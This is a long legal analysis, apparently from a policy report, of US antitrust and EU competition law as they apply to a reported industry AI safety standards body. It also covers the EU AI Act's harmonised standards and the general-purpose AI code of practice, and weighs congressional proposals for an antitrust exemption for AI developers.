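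That protection may not apply everywhere. *Sessions* binds only federal courts in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and one of the three judges dissented. The developer would also take a greater risk if it gave the false figure directly to an agency deciding whether to license the competitor's model. The Supreme Court has said that deception in administrative and judicial proceedings can violate antitrust law, because those settings are less political than a publicity campaign.

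The three state AI laws would help only a little. They forbid a frontier developer to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk from its own models. A developer that hid its model's failures from SAFA could break that rule, but one that lied about a competitor's model would not. The competitor might be able to sue for defamation or false advertising instead.

### What FINRA has that SAFA lacks

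SAFA's founders modeled it on FINRA, the brokers' regulator, but plan to run it without a government overseer like FINRA's, which greatly changes SAFA's legal position. Hovenkamp points out that a standards body can control its own members but can't enforce its rules as a government would unless a government gives it that power.

In 1938, Congress amended the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 to provide for bodies like FINRA. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA. FINRA submits its proposed rules to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, which invites comments and can reject rules that burden competition unnecessarily. A broker that FINRA fines or expels can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

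| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A federal statute | None |
| Who reviews its rules | The SEC | No government agency |
| Who must join | Most brokers who deal with the public | Nobody, under current law |
| Where a punished member can appeal | The SEC, then a federal court | Undecided; no agency has the job |

This kind of supervision can lead to *implied immunity*, where a court finds antitrust law incompatible with another federal law even though Congress never wrote an exemption. The Supreme Court refused to grant this immunity in *Silver*, where the stock exchange had cut off a broker's telephone lines and no agency had the power to review the exchange's action.

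In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court granted the exchange immunity from an investor's antitrust suit over the fixed commissions its members charged. Such commissions would ordinarily be price fixing, but the SEC had statutory power over them, had studied them for years, and had just abolished them. The Court reasoned that antitrust suits would interfere with the SEC's work, since a court might forbid a rate that the agency had allowed.

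*Credit Suisse Securities v. Billing* (2007) went further. Investors accused large banks of making people who wanted shares in new technology companies promise to buy more later at higher prices. The Court held that the banks were immune from antitrust suits over this conduct, although the SEC itself disapproved of much of it. The Court considered whether regulators had authority over the practice, whether they used it, whether securities and antitrust law might impose conflicting requirements on companies, and whether the practice was central to what securities law regulates. It worried that juries would confuse lawful ways of selling shares with unlawful ones, and that banks would avoid both.

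SAFA would fail on the first of these questions because no federal statute puts an agency in charge of its standards. CAISI cannot even compel a developer to submit a model. Neither praise from a White House official nor a voluntary pledge would change that. Courts are also generally reluctant to find implied immunity, and a bipartisan commission advised Congress in 2007 to avoid new exemptions without strong evidence, as the U.S. Department of Justice noted in the NSS Labs case.

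A statute that put SAFA under federal supervision would improve its chances of implied immunity from antitrust law, but would not guarantee it. Implied immunity protects only the particular conduct that an agency supervises, not everything an organization does. An agency might review SAFA's test for biological misuse but not an agreement among SAFA members about which cloud companies to use. Congress can also rule out implied immunity by expressly preserving the antitrust laws, as it did in the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

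### When a state lets an industry write the rules

Under the *state-action doctrine*, which dates from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Sherman Act does not apply to restraints that a state imposes as an act of government. Private companies share this protection only if they meet a two-part test from *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). The restraint must follow a clearly expressed state policy, and the state must actively supervise it.

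In the case, California let wine producers set the prices that wholesalers charged, and punished wholesalers who sold for less. The policy was clear, but no official checked whether the prices were reasonable, so the arrangement failed the second part of the test.

A state cannot exempt an industry group from antitrust law just by making it a state agency. North Carolina's dental board was a state agency, but six of its eight members were practicing dentists. The board sent dozens of letters ordering people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth, a service that many dentists also sold. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by active market participants needs state supervision for antitrust immunity, just as a private group does. The supervisor must not take part in the market, must review the substance of decisions,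 and must have the power to veto or change them.

Suppose a state passed a law letting SAFA decide which models hospitals may use. The law might express the legislature's policy clearly enough for immunity, but SAFA's founders would still have none if no official reviewed SAFA's decisions. An annual report to the governor would not be enough. The state could have an independent agency examine each proposed standard, hear objections from developers it would exclude, and approve, change or reject it. The agency would need staff who understood the tests, and its decision-makers could not come from the companies it supervised.

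The existing laws in California, New York and Illinois fall far short of this test. They do not express a policy of letting developers restrict competition, and no official approves the practices the industry agrees on. The same test would apply if a state licensed private verifiers, those verifiers restricted competition, and the state never reviewed their decisions.

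## European Union law on standardization agreements

A standard that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic write in the United States can break European Union (EU) competition law if it restricts competition in Europe. The main rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its first paragraph covers any cooperation between actual or potential competitors that has the object or effect of restricting competition (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, *The new EU horizontal cooperation antitrust rules*, 2023).

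A restriction *by object* is an agreement so likely to do harm that nobody has to prove its effects. American courts would condemn most such agreements under the per se rule, but in Europe the companies may still offer a defense, though cartels almost never succeed with it. Under Article 101(3), the companies must prove that the agreement brings real benefits, such as better products or technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of those benefits, that the restriction is indispensable to achieving them, and that it does not eliminate competition.

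The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Victims can sue in national courts, but they recover their actual loss with interest, not three times the loss. In Europe, SAFA's founders would probably have more to fear from the regulator than from private plaintiffs, while the reverse is probably true in the United States.

### The four conditions

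The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines explain how it applies Article 101 to cooperation between competitors. The chapter on standards is favorable to them but describes three dangers. Companies may use standard-setting meetings to exchange information that weakens competition. A detailed specification may shut out technologies it does not include. Some companies may be unable to get the finished standard, or the patent licenses they need to follow it, on acceptable terms.

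If the companies have no market power, the Commission considers their standard incapable of having restrictive effects. If the standard might create market power, the agreement will still generally fall outside Article 101 when it meets four conditions:

1. All competitors in the affected markets can take part in writing the standard.
2. The procedure is transparent.
3. Nobody has to comply with the standard.
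4. Every company can get access to the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

The first condition applies to preparatory talks as well as formal meetings, so three companies could not settle everything in private and then invite the others to approve it. The standards body also needs objective and non-discriminatory rules for allocating votes. The affected markets can include testing and certification, so a body like SAFA might have to admit testing firms as well as developers.

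Transparency means that outsiders can learn in good time about planned, current and finished work. The third condition protects members too, because a body that makes its members use only its own standard can stop them from developing something better, even if outsiders are free to ignore the standard.

The fourth condition mostly concerns patents. A company that wants its patented technology in a standard should promise irrevocably, in writing, to license it to everyone on fair terms. For a test of biological misuse, a developer would mainly need access to the written test and to someone qualified to run it.

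The American 2004 Act requires balance between interest groups and a right of appeal, but the four European conditions do not. A body with 20 developers and two customers, each with one vote, could meet all four. European law also protects the companies that write a standard, which the 2004 Act does not, because an agreement that meets the conditions generally does not restrict competition. The companies don't have to notify anyone of the agreement.

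### When a condition is missing

A standard that fails any or all of the four conditions is not presumed unlawful. The companies must assess for themselves whether their agreement restricts competition and, if it does, whether they can justify it. The Guidelines acknowledge different ways of writing standards and treat competition among them as healthy.

A small group is most likely to fail the condition on participation. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new horizontal guidelines standardisation agreements* explains that closed participation may be acceptable in some circumstances, such as when a small group starts the work in order to move quickly and lets all competitors in at the major milestones. It also explains that closed participation causes less concern if the group keeps everyone informed and consults them during the work. SAFA's founders could use this route to draft their first test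 in three months, if Meta and the open-weight developers could still change the draft afterwards.

Good procedure does not make a standard lawful if the standard is part of a plan to exclude competitors. The Guidelines give the example of a national manufacturers' association that sets a standard and then pressures other companies not to sell products that do not comply. Another example is a group of established producers who collude to keep a new technology out of an existing standard. The Commission treats both as restrictions by object. If SAFA's founders pressed cloud providers to drop untested models, their conduct would be close to the first example.

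Under the Guidelines, giving one organization the exclusive right to test compliance goes beyond setting a standard and may restrict competition, although the organization may need some years of exclusivity to recover its startup costs. SAFA would reduce its legal risk by letting any qualified laboratory run its tests.

### What competitors may tell one another

European law can prohibit a *concerted practice*, which is coordination that falls short of an agreement. If a company hears a competitor's commercially sensitive plans at a meeting and stays in the market, the authorities can presume that it took those plans into account. The company can avoid the presumption by objecting openly or reporting the exchange to the authorities.

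If an OpenAI manager told a SAFA working group that the company would hold back its next model until spring, and Anthropic's representative listened and said nothing, a plaintiff in the United States would need further evidence of a commitment to a common scheme. In Europe, Anthropic would have to overcome the presumption that it had used the information. The representative should object at once, make sure the minutes record the objection, and leave if the discussion continues.

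As in the United States, a public announcement can create legal risk. The Commission advises companies not to announce strategic steps that depend on what their competitors do, such as delaying a release if the others delay theirs.

SAFA itself could be liable if it knowingly passed sensitive information between developers to help them coordinate. The Guidelines suggest using an independent trustee, or a "clean team" of employees who take no part in commercial decisions. For example, a trustee could collect every developer's release dates, schedule the tests, and tell each developer only its own slot.

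Joint lobbying is allowed, but the Guidelines limit what companies can say while they prepare for it. In one example, competitors worried about stricter environmental rules may lawfully share past data on their existing products to reach a common position, as long as the data does not reveal their future strategies. If they then discuss products under development and reach an understanding not to sell anything cleaner than the law requires, they restrict competition by object. The Commission's 2021 decision against the German carmakers concerned such an understanding.

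### EMC Development: a fair procedure protects a standard

EMC Development, a Swedish company, wanted to sell a new type of cement. It complained to the Commission about European producers of ordinary Portland cement, their trade association Cembureau, and the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN). EMC argued that the European cement standard favored Portland cement and kept other kinds out of the market.

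The Commission rejected the complaint in September 2005. It had looked mainly at whether the procedure was open, transparent and non-discriminatory, and whether producers had to follow the standard. The General Court saw no clear error in the Commission's conclusions and dismissed EMC's challenge in 2010, as the Court of Justice recounts in its order on EMC's appeal. The appeal failed in 2011.

The case shows that a fair procedure can do much to protect a standard that suits established producers from challenge under competition law. It is less conclusive than *Eliason*, the American refrigerator case, because the European judges reviewed the Commission's decision not to pursue a complaint rather than holding a trial on the cement standard, and the Commission has some freedom to choose its cases. The Guidelines also cite the judgment for the rule that recognized standards organizations such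 as CEN must obey competition law insofar as they act as businesses or associations of businesses.

### SCK and FNK: certified companies that hire only from each other

A crane-hire company whose own cranes are all busy often rents one from a competitor. In the Netherlands, a foundation called SCK certified crane-hire companies, and its rules forbade them to rent extra cranes from companies without its certificate. According to the European Commission's decision, the crane-hire company Van Marwijk and ten other firms complained that SCK shut out uncertified companies and that the trade association FNK imposed fixed rates.

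The Commission fined both organizations, and the Court of First Instance largely upheld its decision in *Stichting Certificatie Kraanverhuurbedrijf (SCK) and Federatie van Nederlandse Kraanbedrijven (FNK) v Commission* (1997). SCK had defended the hiring ban as a way to guarantee safe cranes. The ban might have been acceptable if the system had been open, independent and transparent, and had accepted equivalent guarantees from other systems. But a company with an equivalent certificate from another body could not rent its cranes to SCK's members.

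SCK's scheme was voluntary in the same sense as SAFA's planned standards, since nobody had to get its certificate. The harm came from what certified companies promised about their dealings with uncertified companies. *Radiant Burners* raised a similar problem in the United States, but *SCK and FNK* also provides a practical rule, that certifiers should accept equivalents. If SAFA's members agreed to use only auditors SAFA had approved, they should at least accept auditors whom another competent organization had approved.

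### Fra.bo: a private certifier with a state's duties

Fra.bo, an Italian company, made copper fittings for joining water and gas pipes. DVGW, a private German association, certified the fittings but later withdrew the certificate because Fra.bo had not supplied results for a new 3,000-hour durability test. DVGW had also rejected an Italian laboratory's report on a different test. German law presumed that DVGW-certified fittings met the legal requirements, and hardly anyone in Germany would buy fittings without the certificate.

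Fra.bo relied on the EU rule on the free movement of goods, which normally limits what governments can do. The European Law Blog's *Case C-171/11 Horizontal Effect of Article 34 TFEU* (2012) notes that DVGW was a nonprofit that the German state neither financed nor decisively influenced. The Court of Justice applied the rule to DVGW anyway, because national law treated its certificates as proof of compliance and this restricted sales of products without them, so DVGW in effect decided who could enter the German market.

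A plaintiff who relies on this rule does not have to prove an agreement or market power. The certifier can still justify a restriction, for example on public health grounds, but the Blog criticizes the Court for saying little about how. Schepel (2013) argued in *The New Approach to the New Approach* that the judgment and a new EU regulation on standards had together overhauled the European system, though probably neither the judges nor the legislators had planned it.

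In the American case *Sessions Tank Liners*, a company that had misled a standards body escaped liability because public officials had adopted the resulting code, whereas in *Fra.bo* official reliance on private certificates gave the certifier new duties. If France presumed that any model with SAFA's seal was safe enough for hospitals, SAFA might have to justify refusing to certify a German developer's model. *Fra.bo* concerned goods, but the treaty has a parallel rule for services, which the Court has also applied to private bodies, so SAFA might have this duty even if a model people use online is a service.

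### Harmonised standards under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives some private standards legal weight. Its strictest rules for AI systems apply to *high-risk* uses, such as hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Under Article 40, the Commission asks the European standards organizations to write standards for these rules. If the Commission accepts the result, it cites the standard in the Official Journal of the EU. A company that follows such a *harmonised standard* is then presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

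A standard provides the presumption only if it has been cited, however good it is. Companies can comply in other ways, but they then have to show that their method is good enough. For a small company, the standard may be the only affordable choice. In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private organization writes it.

The Commission made its first request in May 2023 to CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, and their Joint Technical Committee 21 does the work. The committee missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament Research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

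EN 18286, the first standard written for the Act, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a set of requirements for a *quality management system*, meaning the procedures, responsibilities and records that a provider of high-risk AI uses to control its own work. The standard corresponds to Article 17 of the Act and contains no test of what a model can do. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

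A week later it was still the only harmonised standard for the Act. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and other subjects remained in development. A draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), had been circulating since July. The committee had also adopted some international standards as European ones, including ISO/IEC 22989 on AI terminology, but these do not create a presumption of compliance.

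The rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In 2025 the Commission proposed that they start after it found that standards and other support were ready, or by a final date at the latest. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It cites the delay in standards as one reason.

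Fixed dates are better for competition. If the law took effect only when the standards were ready, companies on the committee could postpone their own obligations by working slowly. They would have had an incentive to do so, although there is no evidence that any did.

### The Commission's fallback

*Article 41* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission adopt its own *common specifications* if the standards organizations fail to produce a suitable standard. These specifications give the same presumption of compliance as harmonised standards. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and the organizations must have refused the request, missed the deadline, or produced a standard that does not meet the request or does not adequately address fundamental rights. The Commission must also not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period.

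The AI Act describes common specifications as an exceptional fallback (European Union, 2024). A company that does not follow them must justify its alternative, and the Commission repeals them if a suitable harmonised standard appears later. MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reports that officials had no plans to use common specifications for high-risk systems.

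The Commission's fallback of having officials draft the text weakens any group that wants to block a standard. In the United States, steel conduit makers could keep plastic out of an electrical code by winning one vote. A group that blocked an AI standard in Europe might end up with a text that officials had drafted without it. This threat depends on the Commission's willingness to carry it out, and so far the Commission has preferred to wait.

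### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

Frontier models, SAFA's main subject, fall under a separate part of the AI Act for general-purpose AI models. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models, so it could not adopt common specifications for them under Article 41. Companies use a code of practice instead.

Independent experts led the drafting of the code, and about a thousand people and organizations took part. The final text appeared in July 2025. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

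Signing the code is voluntary. Once the Commission has found the code adequate, a company can rely on it to show that it meets its obligations, but the company gets no presumption of compliance. The Digital Omnibus confirms this difference between relying on a code and having a presumption of compliance, and requires the Commission to publish its assessment of such codes.

The code leaves much open to interpretation. One commitment, for example, requires a developer to assign four responsibilities within the company for managing the most serious risks: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is effective. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to interpreting this commitment and includes a checklist for developers.

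SAFA's planned work on safety promises could include those in the code. A developer that signs the code and interprets it alone makes no agreement with its competitors, but a common interpretation from SAFA would be an agreement. That interpretation could help smaller developers if it were public and optional, but it would be dangerous if the founders used it to agree on the minimum each would do.

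The Commission's encouragement to cooperate would not excuse such an agreement, because European courts excuse companies only when the law compels the conduct or leaves them no room to compete.

### Who writes the European standards

Most experts on Committee 21 come through national standards bodies, which also vote on the final text. Since 2023, only those bodies have been able to make the key decisions on standards the Commission requests. This rule keeps American companies from outvoting European countries, but it has less effect on the early drafts, which the experts write.

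In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of the committee. More than half worked for companies or consultancies, and fewer than one in ten came from civil society. The count does not show whose arguments prevailed. Consultants are also hard to classify, because one may work for a large developer and another for a hospital.

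In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the European consumer organization ANEC says its experts contributed to the standard from the beginning. Outsiders still find the work hard to follow. On November 27, 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to seek more openness from the organizations that write the AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions but cannot force the Commission to act.

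The Commission proposed new rules for the whole standard-setting system in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four. The proposal would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission can use common specifications, and make it easier for smaller companies to take part.

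Another part of the proposal could matter more to SAFA because, if legislators agreed to it, a SAFA test might one day gain legal weight in Europe. At present the Commission can request harmonised standards only from CEN, CENELEC and their telecommunications counterpart, ETSI. The proposal would let other standards bodies contribute and would allow wider use of outside specifications under certain conditions. Much would depend on those conditions, since loose ones would make it easy to bypass the national standards bodies.

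### SAFA under the four conditions

| Condition | SAFA, as reported | Likely result in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted participation | Membership and votes undecided | Missing if only the three founders can vote |
| Transparent procedure | Drafting process unknown | Met if outsiders can follow the work from the start |
| No obligation to comply | Standards reportedly voluntary | Met unless membership rules or agreements with other companies make them binding |
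| Access on fair terms | Unknown | Met if any developer can get the standard and take the test at a fair price |

SAFA could meet all four conditions and keep its focus on frontier models if every competing developer could join the drafting. A body designed only for the European Guidelines could easily fail in the United States, because the 2004 Act also requires balance. Designing the body to satisfy the Act could bring it close to satisfying the Guidelines as well.

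If SAFA kept its test questions secret, it could try to meet the fourth condition by testing every developer's model on the same terms as the founders' models. The Guidelines do not cover confidential tests, so SAFA would have to judge for itself whether this was enough.

If voting were limited to the founders, the Commission would have to examine the agreement's effects on competition, taking into account the founders' combined market share and the availability of other tests. A voluntary test that hospitals ignored would probably do no harm. If most European hospitals insisted on it, the founders would need the defense in Article 101(3). They could argue that testing improves models for their users, but they would also have to explain why this benefit depended on keeping other developers out. That would be difficult if an open group could have written the same test.

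European judges have been more willing than American ones to consider aims other than competition. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice let the Dutch bar ban lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants, because the bar could reasonably consider this necessary for the proper practice of law. The Court later applied similar reasoning to anti-doping rules in sport. The US Supreme Court refused to consider the American engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected safety.

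SAFA might use this argument to defend a proportionate rule that its members test their models before release. It could not use it to defend a boycott of developers who refuse, because the Court held in *European Superleague* (2023) that the argument does not apply to restrictions by object.

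## Whether AI companies need an antitrust exemption to set standards

SAFA's founders can write standards under current American antitrust law, but one of them has asked for protection to cooperate in another way. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12, 2026. Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate how fast they advance. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match a commitment Anthropic had made about evaluators, but said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver.

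AI companies then approached both Congress and federal regulators. The Trump administration called their bid for a broad antitrust exemption "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson had already questioned the companies' sincerity because they were asking both for more safety regulation and for permission to agree among themselves to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

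A joint slowdown limits what companies sell, whereas a common test need not. An exemption for writing standards therefore needs its own justification, which rests on four claims:

1. Common standards would reduce serious risks.
2. Fear of antitrust liability keeps companies from writing them.
3. Existing legal protections do not remove that fear.
4. A narrow exemption would not shelter a cartel.

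### Would common standards make AI safer?

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that competition tempts laboratories to release models before making them safe. OpenAI expresses concern in its charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If every developer ran the same tests, none could get ahead by skipping them.

There is little direct evidence for this, because developers have hardly any common standards to study. A standard also has no effect on companies that ignore it. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that American models' lead over foreign ones had shrunk from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. He partly blamed *distillation*, in which a laboratory trains its model on the answers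 of someone else's. If SAFA's members adopted a new safeguard in January, a foreign model with similar abilities and no such safeguard might appear by summer. Those months could still be valuable if hospitals and power companies used them to repair their software.

Former FTC chair Lina Khan thinks that existing law, the courts and the FTC can deal with dangerous AI products. Hovenkamp replies that such enforcement comes only after the harm, and that if it worked well, fewer industries would write standards in advance. The reply is convincing for disasters whose damage a court could not repair.

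The first claim is therefore plausible, but it only supports having standards. Hovenkamp accepts it and still wants no exemption. He favors a "properly constructed" standards body that courts would judge under the rule of reason.

### Does fear of liability hold companies back?

Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, predicted that without guidance or a safe harbor, cautious company lawyers would probably not let ordinary employees cooperate much with their counterparts at other companies. Meserole testified that the Forum's members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that because of antitrust concerns they had not discussed how to counter it at all.

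Most of this evidence comes from people who want the law changed. The Just Security article, for instance, was written by people whose group advised the sponsors of one of the bills. The article acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating. Felstead points out that when OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated models together in 2025, they used only models already on the market, and suggests that antitrust fears may be the reason. A company might equally refuse to show a competitor its next product for ordinary commercial reasons.

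It is hard to measure how much the fear of antitrust liability reduces cooperation between AI companies. ICLE, a research center that generally favors light regulation, argues that the harm lies mainly in projects that companies narrow, delay or abandon, which outsiders seldom hear about. But ICLE also cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect distillation, although uncertainty about what the law allowed limited their cooperation.

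SAFA is the best evidence against the claim that AI companies need an antitrust exemption to set standards. Three of the companies with the most to lose from an antitrust suit decided to set up this standards body without waiting for an exemption. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Fear of a suit may still weaken SAFA's standards, particularly if its lawyers advise against any condition on releasing a model.

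### Do existing protections leave a gap?

The 2004 Act leaves a standards body's members exposed to treble damages. The limit on damages for joint research depends on a written agreement, and Just Security points out that researchers who discover an urgent risk often need to talk before anyone can draft the agreement.

Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which states how the department views a plan they have not yet carried out. In 2020, it told the organizers of a platform for licensing 5G patents that their plan was unlikely to harm competition. The reviews often take months, which is too slow for a warning about a new attack. But a standard also takes months to write, and SAFA's founders could submit their membership and voting rules before adopting them.

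The larger gap is that a government letter doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. In September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. No ruling had been reported by early December.

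The suit shows how easily a company can be drawn into litigation. If a chief executive asks permission to cooperate, plaintiffs may quote the request to suggest that cooperating without permission would be illegal. The filing is much weaker evidence that a company would lose, because executives can support the same policy without promising each other anything. The case also concerns an alleged slowdown rather than reasonable standard setting, which courts nearly always uphold. A company that only helps to write a voluntary test therefore has more reason to worry about legal bills than about losing.

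### What the proposed laws would cover

Three proposals in Congress would protect some cooperation on AI risks. All of them build on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange certain information about computer attacks without violating antitrust law.

| Proposal | Sharing threat information | Agreeing to delay a model | Writing a standard |
|---|---|---|---|
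| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Protected | Protected after notice to the Justice Department | Not listed; exchanging test methods might qualify |
| Latta amendment | Protected | Talks about a delay protected after notice to the Justice Department and FTC | Not listed; exchanging test methods might qualify |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Protected for cyber threats, including AI-related ones | Not protected | Not protected |

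Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration Act on July 23, 2026, together with two members of the House. Just Security lists six risks that it covers:

- theft or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious harm to critical infrastructure
- loss of people's ability to oversee an AI system or switch it off
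- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- certain weaknesses that let outsiders gain unauthorized access

Representative Bob Latta, one of the House sponsors, had offered a similar text in June. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would protect companies that exchange "information or assistance" about much the same risks. Assistance includes software, data and staff. The permitted purposes include evaluating and testing, so the amendment would probably protect OpenAI and Google if they compared ways of measuring whether a model helps people make biological weapons. It would probably also protect the incident reports that SAFA calls for, at least when an incident involved one of the listed risks. The 2004 Act might not cover those reports even if SAFA qualified.

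The amendment does not mention adopting a standard, certifying a model or deciding who may join a standards body. A startup that lost customers because SAFA's vote was rigged could therefore argue that the exemption did not cover the vote, even if it covered the technical discussions beforehand.

The amendment has a separate provision that may cover a promise not to release any model that fails SAFA's test. It applies to coordinating strategies to delay or limit the release of AI, as long as the companies first give the government written notice. On its face, the provision protects the exchange of information, and a plaintiff could argue that the delay itself remains illegal. But the notice has to describe the "proposed restriction", which suggests that Latta meant to protect the delay too. If so, the exemption would help SAFA most with the promise not to release, which is the part of a standard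 that carries the greatest antitrust risk. It would add little protection for a recommendation that companies are free to ignore.

The draft Great American AI Act, which would also license private verifiers, does the least to protect standard setting from antitrust law. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, it would extend the 2015 law to 2035 and ensure that it covers AI-related threats. A company could use the 2015 law to warn competitors about an AI-assisted attack on their computers, but not to agree with them on a threshold for dangerous biological knowledge.

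Senators sought to put a narrow AI antitrust exemption into the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In mid-November, antitrust experts were still debating whether Congress should create any exemption.

### Could a cartel use the exemption?

Just Security considers abuse of the Collaboration Act highly unlikely. Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk. They would need internal controls to stop employees from using shared information for any other purpose. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop a violation, and a court could halt even good-faith cooperation if it was likely to make the risk worse.

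In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". An anonymous antitrust expert on a panel organized by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Good faith is hard to judge, as in *Allied Tube*, where the steel company that packed the meeting also partly believed its own safety argument.

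The wording of the Latta amendment supports some of this suspicion. Its protection for sharing information does not permit price fixing, dividing markets or boycotts, but its provision on delays does not repeat these limits. Suppose three cloud providers notified the government that they planned to "limit the deployment" of untested models by refusing to host them. They could argue that the omission left them free to organize a boycott. They would still have to prove good faith, and the Justice Department or FTC could seek an injunction, but a startup might lose its customers in the meantime. It might not learn of the plan beforehand, since the amendment would keep the notices from the public.

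The same safeguards also make the exemption less useful to honest companies. The exemption is a defense that the companies must prove, so a plaintiff could still sue, demand internal emails and perhaps take the case to trial. Under the amendment, there is also no exemption if the Justice Department or FTC decides that the companies are not acting in good faith or are unreasonably restricting competition. A company that relied on the exemption in 2027 could find that new officials saw its conduct differently in 2029. Removing these safeguards would give the companies more certainty, but it would also make a cartel easier to hide.

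Felstead suggests another approach to joint pauses, amending the existing law on joint research. Companies could restrict output only after a specific trigger, such as the discovery of a dangerous ability, and only through a public process with a time limit and a review. These conditions would be easier to police than a general test of good faith. A standard that leaves each company free to decide what to release would not need the amendment.

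### The guidance that has not arrived

Guidance from the Justice Department and FTC could reduce the uncertainty without changing the law. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors and did not replace them. They took comments on possible new guidelines from February 23 to April 24, 2026. The FTC asked, among other things, which topics and technologies needed guidance, and gave joint licensing, algorithmic pricing and data sharing as examples. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They had published no new guidelines by early December, so they have not yet said how such guidelines would treat standards.

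The loss of the old guidelines matters less for standards than for other kinds of cooperation. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, from the technology policy institute ITIF, points out that the old guidelines expressly left out competition issues involving standards bodies. The guidelines did contain a general safe harbor for companies that together held no more than 20 percent of a market, but SAFA's founders might well exceed that share. ITIF wants the new guidelines to cover the issues the old ones left out, and *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, a law firm's summary, lists standard setting among the subjects on which comments could be influential.

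Abbott asked the agencies for a safe harbor covering standards with objective technical and safety goals. It would not cover agreements on price or output, or rules that keep competitors out without a technical or investment-based reason. ICLE would give favorable treatment only to safety standards that remain open and nondiscriminatory. Andreessen Horowitz's proposal would exclude companies with market power in concentrated industries. A version of SAFA in which only the founders could vote would have trouble qualifying under any of these proposals.

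Others want the agencies to be stricter. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Provides Comprehensive Analysis of Competitor Collaborations to FTC and DOJ* proposes requiring companies to prove that their justification is not a pretext, and counting only benefits in the market where the harm occurs. Under that rule, SAFA could not justify higher prices for AI models by pointing to safer power stations.

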